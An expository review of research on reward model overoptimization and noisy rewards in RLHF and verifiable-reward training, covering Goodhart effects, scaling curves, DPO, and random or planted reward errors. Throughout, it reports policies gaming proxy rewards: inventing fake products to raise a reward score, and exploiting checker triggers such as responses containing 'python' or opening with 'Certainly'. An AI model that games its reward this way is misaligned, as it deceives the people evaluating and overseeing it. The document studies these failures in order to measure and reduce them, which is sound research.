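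A different penalty could also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio. This raises the penalty for the policy that produces errors above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses from 0.01 to 4.6 nats. The penalty for the policy that produces errors above one million is 9.2 nats, so rarer exploits no longer receive smaller penalties.

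Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty limits reward inflation for heavy tails that fall faster than a power law. In their experiments, the penalty also kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL did. But they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially or attacked the reward model with adversarial tokens, so the experiments don't show that ordinary RLHF needs such a penalty.

### The tails of real reward models

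Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two public reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short responses written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but its scores on Llama's responses looked roughly normal. Those responses are the more relevant test, since no developer would start RLHF from a policy that writes random tokens.

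Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for them, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best string it found scored 2.24, compared with Llama's average of 0.33. But Llama would almost never write that string. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from Llama and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

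This is decent evidence against tails as heavy as 1/t², which would usually have produced at least one score above 100 among 16,000 responses. It is weaker evidence against rare exploits, because a sample of 16,000 would probably miss an exploit that occurs in one response in a million, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences. The tests also measured the tails of the proxy reward rather than those of the error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true reward. A light-tailed proxy suggests light-tailed error, since heavy tails in the error and the true reward would otherwise have to cancel, but results from two fairly small models from 2023 don't establish this for other models.

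### Error that depends on the response

If reward models do have light-tailed errors, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. If the errors were also independent, the gold reward should have kept rising, according to Theorem 4. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably aren't independent, and that responses with large errors tend to be bad in other ways. They acknowledge other possibilities, such as that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors but the public ones don't.

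Independence is a strong assumption because a reward model scores responses from features of their text. Its errors depend on those features, and features such as length or flattery also affect quality. Weakening the assumption even slightly can change the outcome. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. The true reward has a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other responses have no error.

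Suppose we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Their average true reward is about 0.74 at a threshold of 1, but only about 0.32 at a threshold of 4. It falls because only about one response in 30,000 has a true reward above 4, while nearly 2% of all responses are mediocre ones that score above 4 through error. At still higher thresholds, the average rises towards 1, the top of the noisy range. The paper gives this limit as 0, but within the noisy range better responses need smaller errors to pass the threshold. The average true reward can therefore fall even when errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality, as long as the reward model is less certain about mediocre responses than about excellent ones.

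Correlation alone is not enough to produce a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case in which the true reward and the error are jointly normal but correlated. At high proxy scores, the real share of the proxy reward becomes

(Var(true) + Cov) / (Var(true) + Var(error) + 2 · Cov)

where Cov is the covariance between the true reward and the error. With a covariance of zero, this is the formula from Gao and colleagues. The top line equals the covariance between the true reward and the proxy, so the share is negative only if the proxy was already a misleading guide before any optimization. A proxy that starts out helpful stays helpful. For the true reward to rise first and fall later, the relationship between proxy and quality has to change at high scores. A related covariance calculation appears in work on sycophancy, covered in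 a later section.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of such a change with only three possible responses. The true reward is the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy reward is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature that annotators happened to like.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
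|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

By ordinary standards this is a good reward model. Under the reference policy, its correlation with the true reward is 0.88. If we draw pairs of different responses from that policy, it ranks 92% of them correctly, because nearly all of them compare A with B. It makes mistakes only with C, which is rare, and it scores C only 0.02 above A.

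Gans calculates the true reward before training, 0.743, and its limit as beta approaches zero, 0.4. The exponential formula for the optimal policy gives the values in between:

| Beta | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
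| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, which correctly has the higher proxy reward. Once B has nearly disappeared, training can raise the proxy reward further only by moving probability from A to C, whose proxy reward is wrongly higher than A's. The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks and then falls below its starting point. This fall requires no randomness or huge errors. C's proxy reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, but with beta at 0.005 that difference multiplies the odds of C against A by 55.

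The example is deliberately simple, and with only three responses it says nothing about how common such cases are. But Gans also proves a general version. When a reward mixes quality with a spurious feature, the optimal policy weights each level of quality by an extra factor, the average of

exp(spurious part of the reward / β)

among responses of that quality. If the spurious part is independent of quality, this factor is the same everywhere and cancels, as before. Otherwise it favours whichever level of quality has the largest spurious rewards, and more so as beta shrinks. Because the factor averages an exponential, the spread of the errors matters as well as their average. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, it is 1 for responses scored without error. For mediocre responses it is about 7 when beta is 1, and about 3,000 when beta is 0.5.

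Error that is heavy-tailed and also depends on the true reward can do more damage than error with only one of these properties. When heavy-tailed error is independent of the true reward, strong selection returns the average true reward to its original level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the true reward instead falls without limit, even though the errors have the same average and variance at every level of quality. Worse responses have heavier-tailed errors in this case, so the highest proxy scores come from the worst responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe another case, in which large errors go with low true reward and strong selection drives the true reward to its minimum. The true reward falls faster in their case when the error has a lighter tail, because an error of a given size then implies a lower true reward.

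In practice, dependence can arise from generalization error. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are always better, and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it improves quality. This is called extremal Goodhart, and they expect it to be the main reason the gold reward fell in their experiments. They did not test this directly, for instance by checking which features the overrated responses shared, but in other experiments with the same kinds of prompts, they saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

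## Overoptimization measured against a gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured the fall in gold reward that the theories above try to explain. Their gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

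The response with the higher gold score was always labeled as the preferred one, however small the difference, so the data contained no random label noise and no human biases beyond those in the gold model. The gold reward still rose and then fell, so overoptimization does not require noisy labels. The proxies' errors were generalization errors, since each proxy had to approximate the gold model from limited data and with fewer parameters. A later section covers experiments that add label noise to a similar setup.

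### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero and fitted one curve for each method:

best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and b measures how quickly that gain shrinks.

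For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Suppose a reward model used with best-of-N has a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples (10 nats), it falls to 0.66. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see no reason to stop at 150 samples.

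Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results of their later experiment up to N = 60,000 well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances. They kept it despite this because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Gao and colleagues suggest an interpretation of the two formulas, though neither comes from a theory of reward errors. They attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, which is the loss described by the variance-share formula. They attribute most of b to extremal Goodhart. This fits their finding that b shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger, since a larger model should extrapolate better.

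The curves also show that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method may be far too strict or too loose for another.

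### What changes the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold rewards. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, and only b changed. The peak is at exp(a/b − 1), so even a modest fall in b can move it a long way. If a/b rises from 2 to 3, the policy can move 2.7 times as far before its gold reward starts to fall.

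More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. To check whether small datasets did poorly only because they meant too few training steps, Gao and colleagues compared one pass through 2,000 comparisons, four passes through the same 2,000, and one pass through 8,000. The losses on held-out comparisons were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655, respectively, where guessing gives 0.693. After optimization, the four-pass proxy led to no higher gold reward than the one trained for a single pass on the same data, but the proxy trained on 8,000 comparisons led to a substantially higher one. The labels contained no random errors to average out, so the extra comparisons must have helped by covering more prompts and responses.

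The policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than the one with 1.2 billion. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that a much more capable policy might manipulate its reward model in ways these curves don't capture.

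At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without it, but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used their curve to predict the effect of collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

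k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The new comparisons therefore add b · d · log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, but from three to four adds only 0.29 · b · d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design they tried. Training each reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. The diminishing gains match the prediction, but the reward models grew more robust with each round, so a and b probably changed.

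### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget in nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the KL budget K and log M sets the limit. Increasing K helps while it is below log M, but after that only more data, which raises M, helps.

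Their proof uses a simplified model of RLHF. The true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The designers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the prompt or the rewards, and the reference policy picks among the suitable answers without regard to their reward. Under these assumptions, no method can gain more than

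σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average reward by at most σ · √(2K). The earlier figure of 200 nats for a gain of 20 comes from the same formula.

The limit from M follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit any given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those is no better than chance. The best possible outcome is therefore the top response among about 2pM, and the highest of n normal draws averages at most σ · √(2 · log n) above the mean.

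To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and gives their full ranking. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked. The gain is close to σ · √(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when K and log(p√(2M)) are both large. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so with p fixed the gain is at least about 71% of the upper limit.

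The practical advice is to let K grow like log(pM), so each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 more nats. With p at 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 25%. This rule does not fix the value of K, because p is unknown in practice. Even with p at 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.7 in the expression for the achievable gain and 13.3 in the one for the upper limit.

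The theory also predicts that the true reward will plateau, while Gao and colleagues observed it fall. The theory's proxy is the best estimate of the true reward that the comparisons allow, so optimizing past the limit increases KL without raising or lowering the true reward. The true reward falls only if the proxy is worse than this and overrates some responses more than the data justify.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward grows with the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then optimized against the proxies with up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for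 a straight line in M. These results clearly favour logarithmic growth, but the fits for log M and √(log M) are too close to choose between them for this proxy. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

They then repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. They sampled each label using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the gold scores, so labels flipped more often when the two scores were close. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The curve in √(log M) still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, although a curve in log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

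The theory leads to the same conclusion. In the construction above, each response takes part in nearly √(2M) comparisons. If the designers rank responses by win rate, lucky wins average out as M grows. For a given amount of data, noise lowers the gain that the proof guarantees by a factor that depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of true rewards, but that guarantee still grows as √min(log M, K).

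Every prompt in the experiments came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The benefit of more data may come mainly from more prompts. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak, which developers without access to the true reward can't do. They trained no policies and only used best-of-N or reweighted existing responses with the exponential formula.

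### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) leads to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of beta each. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

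As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With a small beta, most policies peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The decline began before they had seen any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same labels can't explain it. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO.

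Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues to these results, using the win rate in place of the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so the results don't show that DPO follows the reinforcement-learning curve rather than the best-of-N one.

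DPO trains no separate reward model, so the policy must be exploiting something else. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave the probabilities of unseen responses largely unconstrained. Suppose one annotator prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and response C is not in the data. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also does. A policy that gives A and B 50% each meets this condition, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%.

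Random label noise produces many such contradictions, but the problem can occur without them. The loss involves only the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it doesn't directly limit C's probability. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single comparison, where no contradiction is possible, and all three methods still moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Generalization error is therefore a plausible cause of the decline in the summarization experiment too, but people labeled that data, so label noise and bias may also have contributed.

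### Telling reward hacking from other failures

When quality and the proxy reward both fall during training, unstable training is a more likely cause than reward hacking, because the policy's mistakes have not raised its reward. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) sorts changes between successive training checkpoints by whether the proxy reward and an outside judge's score each rise or fall. The study used 64 prompts and policies about the size of GPT-2, with a Claude model as the main judge. The table gives the results for PPO without a KL penalty, counting each prompt separately.

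| Type of change | Proxy reward | Judge's score | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | up | up | 26 |
| Reward hacking | up | down | 37 |
| Optimization collapse | down | down | 27 |
| Proxy under-alignment | down | up | 30 |
| Conservative stagnation | unchanged | unchanged | 10 |
| Mixed | one changed, the other did not | one changed, the other did not | 126 |

In one case of reward hacking, the policy was asked about tax software. At an earlier checkpoint it recommended H&R Block and TurboTax, which are real products. Later it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the Claude judge's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10.

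The categories are useful, but the counts are weak evidence that the policy was exploiting its reward model. Both scores changed in 120 cases. The proxy reward rose in 63 of these and the judge's score fell in 64, so about 34 cases would count as reward hacking even if the two scores were unrelated, compared with the 37 observed. Each judge also scored each response only once, and a one-point change on a ten-point scale may mean little.

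Abahana labels a case "evaluator gaming" when scores from the main judge and a second judge, an OpenAI model, move in opposite directions. This happened in 14 of 31 comparisons of average scores between checkpoints, but in only 75 of 1,920 comparisons on individual prompts. Small, unrelated fluctuations in two averages would also go in opposite directions about half the time, so the 14 cases need not mean what the name suggests, that the policy learned to raise one judge's score at the expense of the other's.

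### What a gold model leaves out

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used synthetic judges, partly because people can't score responses fast enough to follow a training run. A gold model is also more consistent than people are, which makes the curves easier to measure. But these experiments can only detect differences between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses a second source of overoptimization, the difference between the labels and what people want. If InstructGPT's annotators rewarded confident wrong answers, the gold model may have learned to do the same, and the experiment would then record an increase in confident wrong answers as a gain in gold reward.

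As with Anthropic's two preference models, the gap between the scores can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both the proxy and the gold model, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judges.

The gold model also has to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model judges stories from a heavily optimized policy.

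They then trained smaller language models to imitate the gold model's judgments and used them as judges during DPO. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained with the immediate-answer judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. In one setting with 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with an immediate-answer judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Raychev and colleagues stress that this ranking depends on their gold model and is not a general measure of human preference. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

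## Which reward errors harm the policy and which do not

The experiments with gold rewards measured the combined effect of all a reward model's errors. Individually, some errors hardly affect the policy, and a few even speed up its improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) works out which errors have which effects under policy gradient, the family of training methods that includes PPO.

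### Probability times advantage

In the simplest version of their theory, the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response to a single prompt. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Policy gradient changes each logit at the rate

probability of the response · (its proxy reward − average proxy reward)

The difference in brackets is the response's advantage. Its sign determines whether the logit rises or falls, and the response's probability scales its effect. The average is over the policy's current responses, so it rises as training succeeds.

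Suppose a policy answers the question about South Africa's president with "Cyril Ramaphosa" (A) 5% of the time, "a member of the ANC" (B) 40% of the time, "Jacob Zuma" (C) 54% of the time, and "Nelson Mandela" (D) 1% of the time. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0.6 for B, which is true but vague, and 0 for C and D, so the policy's average reward is 0.29. The table gives the initial rate of change of each logit, first with correct rewards and then with one error at a time.

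| Error in the proxy reward | A (5%) | B (40%) | C (54%) | D (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.036 | +0.124 | −0.157 | −0.003 |
| C scored 0.1 | +0.033 | +0.102 | −0.132 | −0.003 |
| D scored 1 | +0.035 | +0.120 | −0.162 | +0.007 |
| C scored 0.8 | +0.014 | −0.049 | +0.042 | −0.007 |
| B scored 0 | +0.048 | −0.020 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

Scoring C at 0.1 is nearly harmless. It wrongly ranks C above D, but C's score is still below average, so every logit moves in the same direction as before. Scoring D at 1 is a much larger error, but it changes little because the policy almost never gives D.

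Scoring C at 0.8 harms the policy. C is so common that the error raises the average proxy reward to 0.72, which puts B below average. The policy moves from B to C, and its true reward falls. A still has the highest score, so the policy would eventually move there, but it can stay near C for a long time first. If C outscored A, training would not move the policy away from C, and the result would be reward hacking.

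Scoring B at 0 is also an error, but it helps in the long run. With correct rewards, B's logit initially grows 3.5 times as fast as A's because B is eight times as common. The policy therefore shifts toward B first, and B's share reaches nearly 90% while A's is still about 6%. The shift from B to A is then slow because A is rare and B's reward is only slightly below average. When B scores 0, only A's logit grows. The true reward initially rises about a twelfth as fast, since replacing C with B is no longer rewarded. But if we integrate the equation over time, the true reward reaches 0.9 in about a third of the time it takes with correct rewards.

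Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. A reward error that underrates the mediocre response removes this delay.

An error on a rare response can be harmless early in training and harmful later. The guarantee from Shang and colleagues for rare responses covers a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the response must be for it to hold. Their result is compatible with the example from Gans, in which an overrated response with a probability of 2% took over the policy. Gans calculated the optimal policy, which training may take a very long time to approach.

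The theory assumes a single prompt, a policy much simpler than a neural network, and exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled responses. The equation above also assumes that responses have nothing in common, but in a language model, making one polite answer more likely usually makes other polite answers more likely. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not cause a delay if it resembles the best one, but may permanently block the best one if their features point in opposite directions.

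Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, added the same two requirements to every prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the initial model, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught both. But in other cases with an equally large gap in difficulty, the half-point reward taught both quickly and the stricter one failed.

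### Counting only the harmful mistakes

Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, treats every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own responses, because training should make such a response less likely anyway. That average depends on the policy, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

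To compare the measures, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and usually led to a better choice of reward model. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

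They also tried giving less weight to pairs of improbable responses, as the theory suggests, but this did not consistently help. Errors on rare responses may be harmless, but they don't seem to be the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts so poorly.

### Rewards flipped at random

The cleanest tests of reward noise during reinforcement learning come from mathematics and coding, where a program can check each answer. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They can corrupt the reward in a known way during training, then measure the policy with the correct check.

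Suppose a checker accepts a fraction FP of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a fraction FN of correct ones (false negatives), whatever the answers contain. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − FP − FN

If both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which flipped labels shrink a preference. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict in *Rate or Fate?* that a policy learns if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. When J is positive, they expect noise mainly to slow learning.

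Their programming experiments confirmed the boundary at zero, but noise also lowered the scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the policy scored 20.8 without noise. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. J is therefore an incomplete measure even for random errors.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found more tolerance for noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the reward for a random share of questions, so that every response to an affected question received the wrong reward. Without noise, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions flipped, it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated less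 noise, and Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

Lv and colleagues suspected that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers. Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for a final answer. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about correctness. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points to the peak, and training with 40% of rewards flipped kept about a third of that gain. On this rough comparison, the policy is much less robust to noise than the headline accuracy figures suggest.

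Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on programming problems with Qwen3 8B. They flipped all the test results for a random share of problems. The average reward late in training was within one point of the noiseless result when the share was 20% or less, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the smaller differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

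Flipping the rewards of individual responses did more harm than flipping all the rewards for a problem. At a 10% rate, the best validation reward was 0.864 with individual flips, though from only two runs, compared with 0.891 with whole-problem flips and 0.900 without noise. The way the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates advantages may explain the difference. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get that response's advantage. If all eight programs in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, but flipping one gives that program an advantage of −2.6 and the others +0.4, so training pushes the policy away from a correct program.

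Lv and colleagues expected response-by-response flips to matter little. They used PPO, which does not standardize rewards within a group in this way, so they may still be right about their setup.

Random noise can also change where training ends, because it shrinks reward differences, which has the same effect as raising beta, the weight on the KL penalty. Training for longer cannot undo this. Gupta and Joshi report that random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a KL penalty and a fixed length of training. Part of the drop may have come from leaving out clipping, a standard training safeguard.

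### Random rewards that seemed to work

In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), training with random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, although according to the formula a reward unrelated to correctness should teach nothing. Correct rewards improved accuracy by 29.1 points.

They attribute the effect to clipping, which stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can move between 8% and 12%. A token at 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit is 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. In this model, they raised the share of responses that reason by writing computer code, without running it, from 65% to over 90%. Reasoning this way happens to help this model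 with mathematics. Llama3 and OLMo2 often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Several researchers replied that the model's ability may not have improved at all. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a test the model could not have seen.

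The baseline score may also have been too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that a meaningless prompt improved MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the model's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the original, with official or standardized scores. They argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt.

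Contamination may not explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can also help on uncontaminated data, and Gupta and Joshi cite it for gains in models outside the Qwen family. The paper also disputes the original explanation, finding that clipping makes the policy more deterministic but that this alone is not enough to improve it. The cause is still disputed, but whatever it is, a rise in test scores under noisy rewards is weak evidence that the policy learned from them unless the experiment also includes random rewards and a fresh test.

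### Noise that is not random

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion from Lv and colleagues using a different kind of noise, wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Shao and colleagues had used the same data and reported that training on it still helped, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. The answer key had listed only one of several valid solutions, or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

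After they removed these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained only on wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Smaller shares of wrong answers lowered scores less, starting at an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong.

The equation from Shang and colleagues explains why this noise is so harmful. A model's own mistakes are wrong answers it already gives often, so rewarding them overrates responses that are both bad and probable, like C in the example. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones, because the model could produce them easily. A correction meant for random noise did not help much, even when they gave it the true error rate.

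They also used random whole numbers as reference answers, which left the model well below its starting accuracy. With these answers, a response earns a reward only on the rare occasion that it happens to match, whereas Shao and colleagues gave random rewards regardless of a response's content.

Human mistakes were harmful too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Because the error rate was so high, this result is weak evidence about datasets of ordinary quality.

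Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted reward errors that the policy could learn to exploit. On simple arithmetic tasks, as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any response that opened with "Certainly". When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on the product of how often the policy used the trigger at the start and the advantage it gained from using it. The equation from Shang and colleagues contains the same product, but here it applies to a feature that many responses share.

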